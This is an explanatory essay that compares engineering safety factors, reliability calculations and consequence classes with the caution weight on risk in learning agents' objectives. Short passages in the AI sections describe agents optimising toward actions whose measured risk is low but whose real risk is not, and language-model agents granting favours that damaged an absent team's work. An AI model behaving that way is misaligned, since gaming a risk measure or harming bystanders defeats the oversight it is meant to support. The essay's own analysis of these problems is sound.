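# Engineering safety factors and risk-tiered regulation as models for caution in learning agents

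## What is a safety factor, and what has it to do with a learning agent?

A safety factor is the ratio by which the strength of a structure must exceed the load its designers expect. Engineers apply safety factors to bridges, buildings and aircraft, and toxicologists use a similar method to set acceptable doses of chemicals. Regulators do something related when they sort products into risk classes, which determine the safety requirements for each product, and set stricter requirements for products that can do more harm. All of them give something up to protect against things going worse than planned. Designers of learning agents, AI systems that choose actions by a policy learned from data or experience, face a similar choice. In a common design, one number sets how much task reward the agent gives up for safety, and someone has to decide how large that number should be and whether it should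 be the same in every situation.

### Load, resistance and margin

Suppose a steel rod holds up a small platform, and an engineer expects it to carry at most 10 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of a small car. That maximum is the *load*. The rod's *resistance* is the greatest load it can bear before it fails. If the engineer picks a rod that fails at 20 kN, the safety factor is 20 divided by 10, or 2. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a bridge, which with a safety factor of 2 should resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice.

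The *margin* is the reserve between the expected demand and the point of failure. Engineers can express it as a ratio, which is 2 for the rod, or as a difference, which is 10 kN. The two lead to different requirements when the load changes. At an expected load of 30 kN, the rod needs a resistance of 60 kN to keep a factor of 2, but only 40 kN to keep a reserve of 10 kN. The minimum distance between aircraft in flight is a fixed reserve.

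NASA's engineers use the words differently again. Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012) explain in *White Paper on Factors of Safety* that the factor is a requirement set before the design, and the "margin of safety" is whatever strength the design has beyond that requirement. NASA's standard factor for metal structures is 1.4, so the rod would have to bear 14 kN, and its margin of safety would be 20/14 − 1, or about 0.43. Many textbooks outside aerospace would give the same rod a margin of 2 − 1 = 1.

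"Failure" also needs a definition, because a rod can stretch permanently before it snaps. NASA defines separate safety factors for these two events. Galambos (1981), in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, prefers to define strength as the force at which a structure reaches a clearly specified "limit state", which may be fracture, buckling, vibration or too much bending.

### Variability, ignorance and consequence

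One reason for choosing 20 kN rather than 11 is that steel differs from bar to bar and loads differ from year to year. Engineers measure this variability with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the American data that Galambos compiled, it was 0.10 for the yield stress of steel in beam flanges and 0.37 for the strongest wind load in fifty years. In *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, Elishakoff (2001) derived the safety factor required for a given reliability under several assumptions about how stress varies, and concluded that more variation calls for a larger factor.

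A second reason is ignorance. The theory behind the formula for the rod's strength may be imperfect, the rod may fail in a way nobody has thought of, or somebody may have made an error, such as misplacing a decimal point. Hansson lists these three among five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover. The other two, higher loads and worse material than foreseen, are forms of variability, and engineers can often describe them with probabilities. The first three are harder to describe that way. As Hansson points out, it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. One of the textbooks Elishakoff quotes suggests that "factor of ignorance" might be a better name for the safety factor.

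The two are not sharply separated. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, places "statistical uncertainty" between physical variability and errors in the model. Engineers test a limited number of bars, so they know the spread of strengths only roughly. Testing more bars reduces this uncertainty but doesn't make the bars less variable. The uncertainty is greatest at the extremes, where failures happen. Test data often fit two probability curves equally well in the middle of the range, but those curves can diverge widely further out.

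Engineers also disagree about how much ignorance a safety factor should cover. Raju and colleagues say that NASA's factor is not meant to cover uncertain external loads or poorly understood failure modes. The European design code, as presented in Formichi's *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025), makes no allowance for gross human errors and leaves them to checking and supervision. A factor of 1.5 may therefore protect against different things in different fields.

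The third reason is the consequence of failure. If the platform hung over the entrance to a school instead of an empty yard, most people would want a stronger rod, even though the steel and the formula are the same. Raju and colleagues' considerations for choosing a factor include whether failure would be catastrophic and whether the mission carries a crew. Severity makes a large difference in toxicology, where the usual factor is 100. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* traces that number to two American toxicologists, who in 1954 proposed dividing a dose harmless to laboratory animals by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now often explain it as 10 for differences between animals and humans, times 10 for differences among humans. Regulators have used factors of 1,000, 2,000 and even 5,000 for substances they believe to have severe effects.

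Variability and ignorance affect how likely a rod with a given margin is to fail, while consequence affects how unlikely its failure ought to be. A single safety factor combines all three, and its history may not help to separate them. For example, Raju and colleagues recount how aircraft came to have a factor of 1.5. In 1932, there was evidence that the parts of successful aeroplanes did not deform permanently in service. The usual aluminium alloy of the day broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded, so 1.5 became the accepted factor against breaking. Commercial transport aircraft still use it. We can't tell from this history how much of the 1.5 allows for uneven metal, how much for bad theory and how much for the danger to passengers.

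### From one number to failure probabilities

Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but numerical safety factors date from the nineteenth century. Hansson traces the term to a manual of applied mechanics that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. For about a century afterwards, most codes relied on a single factor that experienced people judged sufficient. A typical rule kept the stress in steel below 60% of the level at which it yields, a factor of 5/3. Bruce Ellingwood writes in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a history from the American standards institute NIST, that no one knew what risk of failure this implied. The results were still good. Thoft-Christensen gives an average of 14 deaths a year from structural failure in the United Kingdom in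 the early 1970s, about half of them during construction.

Engineers next split the safety factor into partial factors, each for one kind of load or one material, because they know some quantities better than others. They can predict the weight of a building more closely than the weight of its occupants and furniture, so an American draft of 1981 multiplied the first by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. Hungary had written partial factors into a national code in 1950, despite the reservations of its leading engineers. *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding* (Szalai and Lenkei, 1992) describes a 1952 meeting in Moscow at which opponents warned that the method would confuse engineers and do economic damage. Its developer, A. A. Gvozdev, pointed to two Hungarian students in the room, whose country had used it for two years without difficulty. The Soviet Union adopted the method in 1955.

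*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) went further, arguing that the probability of failure was the only rational measure of safety and should replace the conventional safety factor. Galambos (1972), in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, saw the two approaches as idealised extremes. Using a single factor implies that nothing about loads and strengths can be quantified statistically, while using only the probability of failure implies that everything can.

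The profession adopted an approach between these two. In 1979 Ellingwood and three colleagues worked out how reliable existing American designs were, chose target reliabilities from the results, and calculated load factors that would come close to those targets. The American load standard adopted their factors in 1982. The European code now rests on similar reasoning. Designers still multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.50, but these partial factors meet, on average, a target stated as a reliability index, which is a distance from failure in standard deviations.

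### The caution parameter of a learning agent

A learning agent has a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The reward measures success at the task, such as parcels delivered or code that works, but it usually leaves out a great deal that people care about. An agent's mistakes can also be serious. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent with access to tools may already have made a change that nobody can undo.

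One simple remedy is to subtract a penalty:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{risk}$$

Here "risk" stands for any measure of danger or unwanted impact, and λ (lambda), the caution parameter, sets how much expected task reward the agent gives up for safety. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes a formula of this form for an AI that should achieve a goal, such as filtering spam, without changing the world in any important way. The paper also puts an upper bound on the reward, because otherwise a large enough gain on the task could outweigh any penalty.

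Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with a reward of 10 and a risk of 4, or a long route with a reward of 7 and a risk of 1, and each route's score is its reward minus λ times its risk. When λ is 0.5, the short route scores 8 and the long one 6.5, so the robot takes the short route. When λ is 2, the scores are 2 and 5, so it takes the long one. Once λ passes 7, both routes score below zero and the robot does best by staying in the depot. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes this pattern more generally, noting that too small a λ may leave the harm in place and too large a λ keeps the agent from doing its job. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. The robot takes the long route for any λ between 1 and 7. Where the suitable range is narrower, a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps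 can miss it and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

Even a well-chosen λ has a drawback, as extra steel does. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested several penalties on agents that learned to create or remove patterns without disturbing others nearby. The penalty almost always lowered performance on the task, and no single value was clearly the right one. Language model agents showed a similar drawback in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), where they could grant favours, some of which damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on that damage cut the rate of harm among these favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%.

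λ is only partly like a safety factor. A safety factor of 2 is a pure ratio, so it means the same for a rod as for a crane. λ converts units of risk into units of reward, and its size is meaningless unless one knows both scales. If somebody multiplies all the robot's rewards by ten, the robot goes back to the short route at a λ of 2.

The three reasons for a reserve also divide differently between the risk term and λ. If the designer measures risk as expected harm, the risk term can cover both chance and severity. If the term only counts the objects the agent has disturbed, a broken mug counts as much as a broken heirloom, and the designer has to make up for the difference through λ. Ignorance fits more naturally into λ. On one loose reading, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* takes from earlier work, λ expresses how wrong the designer believes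 the stated reward may be.

### One λ everywhere, or a λ for each situation

A uniform margin applies one factor or rule to all cases, while a local margin depends on the site, the material or the situation. For an agent, a uniform margin means a single λ. The agent's caution still varies from place to place because the risk term does, but each unit of risk subtracts the same amount of reward on an empty road as outside a school. A local margin replaces λ with λ(*s*), a value for each situation *s*. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does this for a driving agent, with a λ that is zero wherever the situation is safe.

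A single weight λ on risk would be enough if the risk measure were right in every situation and only the total harm mattered. There is reason to use a local λ, which varies by situation, if the measure is less reliable in some situations than in others, or if people want a limit that holds at every moment.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard method in which the designer sets a budget for safety costs and training raises λ whenever the agent exceeds it. This resembles the code-writer who sets a target reliability and works back to the factors. But the budget applies to whole runs, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent can break a limit at particular steps and still stay within the budget. They argue that using one λ to enforce limits that should hold in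 every state usually makes an agent too cautious where it is safe and leaves it unsafe where there is danger. Their alternative, a λ for every situation, is harder to train because the agent has to learn these values from limited experience, and a high value learned near a hazard can also raise λ in safe situations close by.

Structural engineers and regulators have faced this choice for much longer, and have tried both uniform and local margins. What they learned may not hold for an agent that learns and optimises. A steel rod does not change its behaviour in response to its safety factor, but training pushes an agent toward whatever scores well, which can include actions whose measured risk is low but whose real risk is not.

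## How is a margin worked out from the variability of load and material?

Suppose the rod under the platform has an average strength of 20 kN, and the greatest load in the platform's life averages 10 kN. The platform falls if the load exceeds the rod's actual strength. The probability of this depends on how widely strength and load vary, as well as on the ratio between their averages.

### From two spreads to one probability

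Write *R* for resistance and *S* for load. Suppose that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that they are independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. The reserve is *R* − *S*, and the rod fails when it drops below zero. Its mean is the mean of *R* minus the mean of *S*. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, because an unusually heavy load eats into the reserve just as an unusually weak rod does. Dividing the mean of the reserve by its standard deviation gives the reliability index:

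$$\beta = \frac{\text{mean } R - \text{mean } S}{\sqrt{\text{var } R + \text{var } S}}$$

So β is the number of standard deviations between the expected reserve and failure. The difference of two independent normal variables is also normal, so the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. This derivation appears in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, the 1980 National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) report in which Ellingwood and his three colleagues proposed their load factors.

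Let the rod's strength have a coefficient of variation of 10%, which is a standard deviation of 2 kN. If the load also varies by 10%, its standard deviation is 1 kN, and

$$\beta = \frac{20 - 10}{\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}} = 4.47$$

The failure probability is then about 4 in a million. If the load varies by 30%, its standard deviation is 3 kN, β drops to 10/√13 = 2.77, and the probability rises to about 3 in a thousand. Both rods have a safety factor of 2, but the one with the more variable load is about 700 times as likely to fail. As a rough guide, Galambos equates each extra unit of β with a tenfold drop in the probability of failure.

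The calculation also runs backwards. Suppose the engineer wants a β of 3.8, the European code's usual target over fifty years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Let *k* be the safety factor, the ratio of mean resistance to mean load, and let *V* be the load's coefficient of variation. Then *k* has to satisfy

$$k - 1 = 3.8\sqrt{(0.1k)^2 + V^2}$$

The solution is about 1.77 for a load that varies by 10% and about 2.48 for one that varies by 30%. The unknown *k* appears on both sides of the equation because raising the rod's average strength by 1 kN also raises its standard deviation by 0.1 kN. Some of the added steel therefore only offsets this extra variation.

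Engineers have to combine figures from several sources to get the 10%. For a continuous steel beam, Galambos combined 0.10 for the yield stress of the steel, 0.05 for its dimensions and 0.07 for the gap between the strength predicted by theory and that measured in 41 tests. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.13. The 0.07 measures part of the engineer's uncertainty, the error in the formula, but only for beams like those tested.

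### The design point

To find how much of the margin in a factor of 2.48 is due to the load and how much to the steel, engineers measure load and strength in standard deviations from their means. Each combination of load and strength is then a point on a plane. The origin is the average rod under the average load, and combinations become less likely at the same rate in every direction from it. The combinations in which the load just equals the strength form a straight line. β is the shortest distance from the origin to that line, and the nearest point on the line, the *design point*, is the most likely combination at which the rod fails.

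For the rod with the factor of 2.48, the design point lies at 18.8 kN. The load is then 88% above its mean and the strength 24% below. For the rod with the steadier load and the factor of 1.77, the design point lies at 11.9 kN, where the load is only 19% above its mean and the strength is 33% below. Most of the margin goes to whichever quantity is the more uncertain. In general, the value of a normal variable at the design point is

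$$\text{design value} = \text{mean} \times (1 - \alpha \beta V)$$

where *V* is now the coefficient of variation of the variable in question and α, its sensitivity factor, lies between −1 and 1. It is negative for loads and positive for strengths, and the squares of all the sensitivity factors add up to 1. Each square is that variable's share of the total variance. The load accounts for 24% of the variance when it varies by 10%, and for 59% when it varies by 30%.

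Real structures have more than two variables, and the boundary between standing and failing is usually curved. The *first-order reliability method* replaces the curved boundary with a flat one that touches it at the design point. A computer has to find that point by improving a guess until β stops changing. Earlier methods worked from the average values, and their answer depended on how the engineer wrote the problem down. In one example from the National Bureau of Standards, a steel beam had a β of 3.97 when the engineer compared bending strengths and 4.28 when comparing stresses, although the two conditions were algebraically the same. Working at the design point gave 5.14 either way.

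### Characteristic values and partial factors

Designers usually start from a deliberately low estimate of a material's strength and a deliberately high estimate of the load. The low estimate is called the *characteristic value*. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Reduced reinforcement through reduced material partial factors* defines it as the strength that 95% of samples should exceed. The high estimate might be the load that has a 5% chance of being exceeded during the life of the structure. For wind and snow, it is often the load that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. The structure's own weight varies so little that codes frequently use its mean.

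A partial factor covers the remaining distance from the characteristic value to the design point. Designers multiply the load by its factor and divide the strength by its own, and the design passes if the factored strength is at least as large as the factored load. The results for the two rods, with a β of 3.8 and 95% and 5% levels as characteristic values, are:

| | Load varies by 10% | Load varies by 30% |
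|---|---|---|
| Mean resistance needed | 17.7 kN | 24.8 kN |
| Design point | 11.9 kN | 18.8 kN |
| Characteristic load | 11.6 kN | 14.9 kN |
| Partial factor on the load | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| Characteristic resistance | 14.8 kN | 20.7 kN |
| Partial factor on the resistance | 1.25 | 1.10 |

The steady load has a partial factor of almost 1 because its characteristic value already contains nearly all the margin it needs. A partial factor therefore means little without the characteristic value it goes with. For the same rod and the same safety, the overall factor is 2.48 when measured between averages and 1.39 when measured between characteristic values.

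A code-writer can't find the design point of every future building, so the European code fixes the sensitivity factor at 0.8 for the most important strength and −0.7 for the most important load (Jacinto, Santos and Neves, 2020, *Calibration of partial safety factors using FORM*). The squares of these two numbers add up to 1.13 instead of 1, so this shortcut errs on the safe side. It would require overall factors of 1.82 and 2.58 for the two rods, slightly more than the 1.77 and 2.48 required by the exact calculation.

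The choice of probability curve can matter more. Jacinto and colleagues calculated the partial factor on a load for a β of 3.8 under four different curves. When the load varied by 5%, the factors ranged from 1.05 to 1.10. When it varied by 30%, they ranged from 1.20 for the normal curve to 1.64 for the Fréchet curve. Engineers use the Fréchet curve for extreme weather, and it gives very high values a larger probability. The calculation is therefore least dependable for the most variable loads, which also need the largest margins.

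The normal curve also causes problems when it is used for strength. In the equation for *k*, no safety factor is large enough to reach a β of 3.8 once the strength varies by more than about 26%, because a normal curve that wide gives too many rods an impossible strength below zero. Jacinto and colleagues call the normal curve questionable for strengths that vary by more than 25%. Other curves give finite safety factors at that level of variation.

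### How American practice changed

With a single safety factor, American designers added up the loads and kept the resulting stress below a set fraction of the material's strength. The National Bureau of Standards report describes two roofs designed by this rule for the same snow load, a heavy concrete slab and a thin folded plate. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because most of its load is its own weight, which is more predictable than snow.

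The single factor could also be unsafe when one load offset another. In the report's example, a wall's weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side apart with a stress of 500, leaving a net pull of 100. The material can bear a pull of 200, so the wall appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the stress from the wind is only 20% higher than expected, the net pull rises to 600 − 400 = 200 and the wall cracks. The report links this weakness to the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

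*Load and resistance factor design* combines partial factors on the loads with one that reduces the strength. For a steel beam that carries its own weight and the people and furniture above it, the 1981 draft required

$$0.85 \times \text{strength} \ge 1.2 \times \text{permanent load} + 1.6 \times \text{occupancy load}$$

Snow also had a factor of 1.6. Together, the two load factors raise the total load by 30% on a roof whose weight is three times the snow load, and by 50% on a roof where the snow load is three times the weight. The margin therefore depends on the mix of loads, even though the factors are the same for every roof. For the wall in the wind, the designer has to count only 90% of the weight that resists the wind and 130% of the wind load. This gives a pull of 650 − 360 = 290, so the design fails the check before the wall is built.

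The load factors also allow for the low chance that the heaviest snow and the strongest wind in fifty years will come on the same day. The designer takes one load at its lifetime maximum and the others at more ordinary levels, then repeats the check with a different load at its maximum. Earlier codes dealt with this by cutting the total load by a quarter, or by allowing a third more stress, whenever the loads included wind or earthquakes.

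Galambos designed one continuous steel beam by three methods. The single-factor rules led to a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. The new method led to one weighing 50 pounds per foot, nearly a fifth less, with a β of 3.5. Plastic design, an existing alternative, led to the same 50-pound beam.

Engineers could split the safety factor without using probability theory. The American concrete code was already multiplying permanent loads by 1.4 and occupancy loads by 1.7, numbers its committee had chosen largely by judgement. Ellingwood and his colleagues added a way to check such numbers against each other. In the existing designs they examined, the reliability index β varied considerably between materials and loads. They used the typical values as their targets, which were about 3.0 for weight, occupancy and snow, 2.5 for wind and 1.75 for earthquakes.

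They chose not to raise the lower values for wind and earthquakes. Buildings did not seem to be failing more often in wind than would be expected from the figures for weight and snow. They thought the calculation might leave out real sources of strength, such as the cladding, which takes some of the load off the frame. They said a technical report was not the place to settle the matter, and asked the profession to justify the lower values or agree to raise them.

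They also compromised by using the same load factors for all materials. Separate calculations for steel and masonry would probably have produced different load factors, but two sets would confuse a designer who combines the materials in one building. Each material's own committee chose its strength factor. According to NIST, the steel institute adopted the load factors in its 1986 specification, and later codes for timber, concrete and bridges followed the same approach.

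The bridge code's target also came from past practice. *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), Dennis Mertz's column in the bridge engineering magazine ASPIRE, explains that the average member in a sample of bridges built to the previous rules was found to have a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, or a β of 3.5. That average became the target for new bridges. Mertz concludes that the level of safety "is still relatively subjective", since the old factors were originally chosen by judgement.

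Fitting the factors to past practice is reasonable because few of the older structures had failed. But that record shows only that the old margins were large enough, and they may have been larger than necessary. Calibration makes designs more consistent with one another, but it also carries any excess into the new code. The question is open again in Europe, where Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, report a continuing discussion about targets and load factors for the second generation of the European code.

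### What measuring an existing structure changes

A code's safety factors have to suit every structure of a given type. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, points out that code-writers therefore set them for whole groups of design situations, using general assumptions about uncertainty and consequences. Once a structure is built, an engineer can find out where it falls within its group.

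The rod with a mean resistance of 24.8 kN was chosen to give a β of 3.8 under a load with a coefficient of variation of 30%. Part of that 30% may have come from the designer not knowing what equipment the owner would put on the platform. If an engineer then weighs the equipment, finds that the mean load is 10 kN as expected, and can reduce the coefficient of variation to 10%, β rises to about 5.5. A rod with a mean resistance of only 17.7 kN would have been enough for a β of 3.8. If the mean load turns out to be 15 kN instead, β falls to about 3.4, even though the engineer knows the load far better than before, and the rod would need a mean resistance of 26.6 kN to bring β back to 3.8.

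Both effects can appear in one structure at different times. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes a steel structure that engineers inspect for fatigue cracks in its tenth year. At first β rises, because they now know the size of the crack. Some years later β falls below the original forecast, because the crack was larger than they had hoped and keeps growing.

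The calculation should also include measurement error. Vrouwenvelder notes that an inspector can miss a crack, and that a crack measured at 3 mm may really be 2 or 4 mm. A crack can also be a sign that the loads are heavier than assumed, so finding one may change the estimate of the load as well as the strength. Since inspections cost money, Vrouwenvelder suggests working out beforehand which results would change the decision and how likely they are. An inspection is not worth paying for if no plausible result would change whether the owner repairs the structure.

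Some codes apply the same reasoning to structures not yet built. Under the European concrete code, as the Institution of Structural Engineers explains, the partial factor on the steel can drop from 1.15 to 1.10 if the contractor keeps the dimensions and the position of the steel bars within tighter limits. If the concrete's strength also varies by no more than 10%, its factor drops from 1.5 to 1.4. Columns designed this way in the United Kingdom have needed much less steel. The lower factors save little or nothing where a limit other than strength, such as how far a beam may bend, determines the size of a part.

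The 2023 edition of the code offers a simple formula for adjusting such factors in more situations. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete* (2026) compares the formula with more exact methods on two invented examples, in which strength is the product of three varying quantities. In one example, the formula gave a β of 4.29 and a detailed simulation gave 3.57, which means failure is about twenty times as likely as the formula implies. In the other, the values were 4.98 and 4.56. The formula erred on the unsafe side in both, though two invented examples can't show how often this happens in real designs. The same study found that small changes in the assumed variability could shift β considerably, so an engineer who wants to use a smaller factor needs good evidence for the variability assumed.

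### What the calculation assumes

All these results depend on knowing the probability curves. Lognormal curves, for example, exclude negative values and have a longer tail of high values. If the strengths and loads of the two original rods, which have a safety factor of 2, follow lognormal curves with the same means and coefficients of variation as before, the failure probability under the variable load rises from 3 in a thousand to about 9 in a thousand. Under the steady load, it falls from 4 in a million to about 0.4 in a million. Test data seldom show which curve is right at the extremes, so the National Bureau of Standards calls such probabilities "notional" and recommends using them to compare designs, not to predict how many will fail.

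The formula for β also assumes that load and strength are independent. Suppose a leaking tank both adds weight to the platform and rusts the rod. Heavy loads then tend to coincide with weak rods. With a correlation of −0.5 between load and strength, the normal calculation for the variable load gives a β of 2.29 instead of 2.77, and failure becomes about four times as likely. Engineers can include such a correlation if they know about it.

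Engineers also have to know how the structure can fail, since each calculation starts from a formula for one kind of failure. The β for a rod snapping doesn't cover failure of the bolt that holds it, and even a β for every part doesn't give the reliability of the whole structure. Mertz explains that a bridge with several girders is often safer than any one of them, because the others take over some of the load when one begins to give way. A platform that hangs from four rods and needs all of them is less safe than a single rod. The calculation also leaves out hazards that nobody thought of and gross errors in design or construction.

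Finally, the load must not respond to the design. Strengthening a roof doesn't change the probability curve for the snow that falls on it. But once engineers have strengthened a bridge, hauliers may send heavier lorries across it, and the old traffic records will then understate the load. Vrouwenvelder leaves vandalism and terrorism out of the analysis as "extremely difficult to model", because the people behind them are usually trying to produce a load greater than the resistance.

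## How much should the margin grow with the stakes?

The target reliability was a given in the calculations so far, and code-writers have mostly taken it from older designs. A designer can also choose it by finding the margin that minimizes the combined cost of extra steel and collapse.

### The cheapest margin

Let *m* be the margin, expressed as a difference in kN. Each extra kN costs an amount *c*, and a failure causes damage *D*. Suppose that the failure probability *P* falls exponentially as the margin grows:

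$$P = P_0\,e^{-m/a}$$

Here *P*₀ is the failure probability without any margin. The spread *a* is the extra margin that makes failure about 2.7 times less likely, and it is large when loads or strengths vary widely. The designer wants the lowest value of

$$cm + P_0 D\,e^{-m/a}$$

The first term is the cost of the margin and the second is the expected loss, *PD*. A little more margin raises the first term at a rate of *c* per kN and lowers the second at a rate of *PD*/*a*. Adding steel pays until the two rates are equal, which gives

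$$P = \frac{ca}{D}, \qquad m = a\,\ln\frac{P_0 D}{ca}$$

If *P*₀*D* is less than *ca*, even the first bit of steel costs more than it saves, and the best margin is zero.

This result comes from work on dikes. In February 1953 the sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig balanced the cost of raising the dikes against the expected losses from all future floods. At 4% interest, the present value of those losses is 25 times the expected loss in a single year. Tide records from Hook of Holland closely fitted an exponential curve, and he estimated that each extra 75 cm of height cut the yearly chance of the sea rising above the dike by a factor of ten. Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, derives the same optimum for buildings.

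Suppose that the rod has a *P*₀ of 0.5 and a spread *a* of 1 kN, that each kN of margin costs $100, and that a failure does $1 million of damage. The best failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, which requires a margin of 8.5 kN. If the damage rises to $10 million, the best failure probability falls to 1 in 100,000, but the margin grows by only 2.3 kN, to 10.8 kN, which costs another $230. In general, raising the stakes tenfold adds about 2.3*a* to the margin, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3.

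The cheapest design leaves an expected loss of *ca*, or $100 in both cases, however much is at stake. A fixed failure probability therefore stops being optimal when the property at risk becomes more valuable. Eijgenraam (2009) raises this objection to van Dantzig's own solution in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*.

A wider spread raises both the best margin and the best failure probability. If *a* is 2 kN instead of 1, the best margin for $1 million of damage rises from 8.5 to 15.6 kN, and the best failure probability doubles to 2 in 10,000. The designer buys more steel and still accepts more risk, because each kN reduces the risk by less. Once the spread is so wide that the best margin is no larger than *a*, widening it further shrinks the best margin, because extra steel then reduces the risk too little to justify its cost.

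Errors in *D*, *c* and *P*₀ have a fairly small effect on the margin, since they appear only inside the logarithm. Overestimating the damage by a factor of two adds 0.7*a* to the margin. An error in *a* matters much more. Köhler points out that the optimum depends only on how fast the failure probability falls as the design gets stronger. Gross errors can therefore make up much of the real risk without changing the best margin, provided that extra strength does little to prevent them.

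### If extreme loads are more common

The exponential curve was fitted to a few decades of tides. Van Dantzig found no sign of an upper limit to the height of a flood, and the highest floods on record tended to be higher than the curve predicted. He conceded that nothing guaranteed the curve would hold far beyond the data.

Suppose instead that the failure probability falls as a power of the margin:

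$$P = P_0\left(\frac{m}{a}\right)^{-n}$$

for margins larger than *a*. The Fréchet curve for extreme weather has a tail of this kind. The same balancing of costs now gives

$$m = a\left(\frac{n P_0 D}{ca}\right)^{1/(n+1)}$$

so the margin grows as a power of the stakes instead of their logarithm. When *n* is 2, tenfold stakes multiply the margin by the cube root of 10, about 2.15. With the same costs as before, the best designs for the rod are:

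| Tail | Damage of $1 million | Damage of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, *a* = 1 kN | 8.5 kN, fails 1 in 10,000 | 10.8 kN, fails 1 in 100,000 |
| Exponential, *a* = 2 kN | 15.6 kN, fails 2 in 10,000 | 20.3 kN, fails 2 in 100,000 |
| Power law, *a* = 1 kN, *n* = 2 | 21.5 kN, fails 11 in 10,000 | 46.4 kN, fails 23 in 100,000 |

Under the power law, the failure probability falls less than fivefold when the stakes rise tenfold, and the remaining expected loss more than doubles. Whether high stakes call for a slightly larger margin or a much larger one therefore depends on the tail of the curve, where data are scarcest. Van Dantzig noted, however, that his calculation uses the curve only over a short range around the chosen height, so an engineer who knows the slope there does not need the rest of the curve.

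### A table of targets

Few designers carry out this optimisation for a single building. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of specialists, has used cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures to draw up a table of targets. In JCSS's *Target Reliability*, the values of β and the matching failure probabilities apply to one year:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
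|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

As in the formula, the acceptable probability of failure is lower when failure would do more damage and higher when safety costs more. The middle case is the most common.

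JCSS bases the columns on the ratio of total cost, meaning construction plus the direct costs of failure, to construction cost. Consequences are minor if the ratio is below about 2, as for farm buildings and masts; moderate between 2 and 5, as for offices and flats; and large between 5 and 10, as for hospitals, theatres and main bridges. JCSS also recommends a higher target for parts that would collapse without warning, because people would have no time to get out. Existing structures usually get a lower target, because strengthening them costs more than building them stronger in the first place.

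The rows have no comparable definition. For an office block, the choice of row changes the acceptable failure probability a hundredfold, from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in a million. Köhler complains that without a clear definition any choice of target remains ambiguous. In his course slides *Target Reliability II* (2025), he still describes the table as current but says it is hard to tell which class a structure belongs to. He prefers to read the best β off a graph, using the structure's own costs, interest rate and expected life.

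JCSS recommends a lower reliability target when uncertainty is high, which can seem backwards. If the load or the strength has a coefficient of variation above 40%, as in many earthquakes and accidents, high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. If both coefficients are below 10%, JCSS recommends a higher target because it costs very little. Existing American buildings already had a lower β for earthquakes than for ordinary loads.

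A lower target can still require a larger margin when the load varies more. Suppose a rod's strength varies by 10%, and both its strength and the greatest load in a year are normally distributed. A β of 4.2 then requires a safety factor of 2.27 if the load varies by 20%, and 3.58 if it varies by 50%. Moving up one row in the table, to a β of 3.3, reduces the second factor to 2.91, which is still well above 2.27. The advice also concerns variability that the engineer has measured or can estimate, so it doesn't justify lowering the target when the loads are unknown.

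### From consequence class to load factor

Most national codes take no explicit account of the cost of safety, as Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, observes. They sort structures by consequence alone. The European standards body's draft of the revised code, CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), puts barns and storage buildings in a lower class, homes and offices in a normal class, and grandstands and concert halls in a higher one. The designer then multiplies the load factors of 1.35 and 1.50 by a consequence factor:

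| Consequence class | Multiplier on loads | Target β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.9 | 3.3 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Normal | 1.0 | 3.8 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Higher | 1.1 | 4.3 | about 1 in 100,000 |

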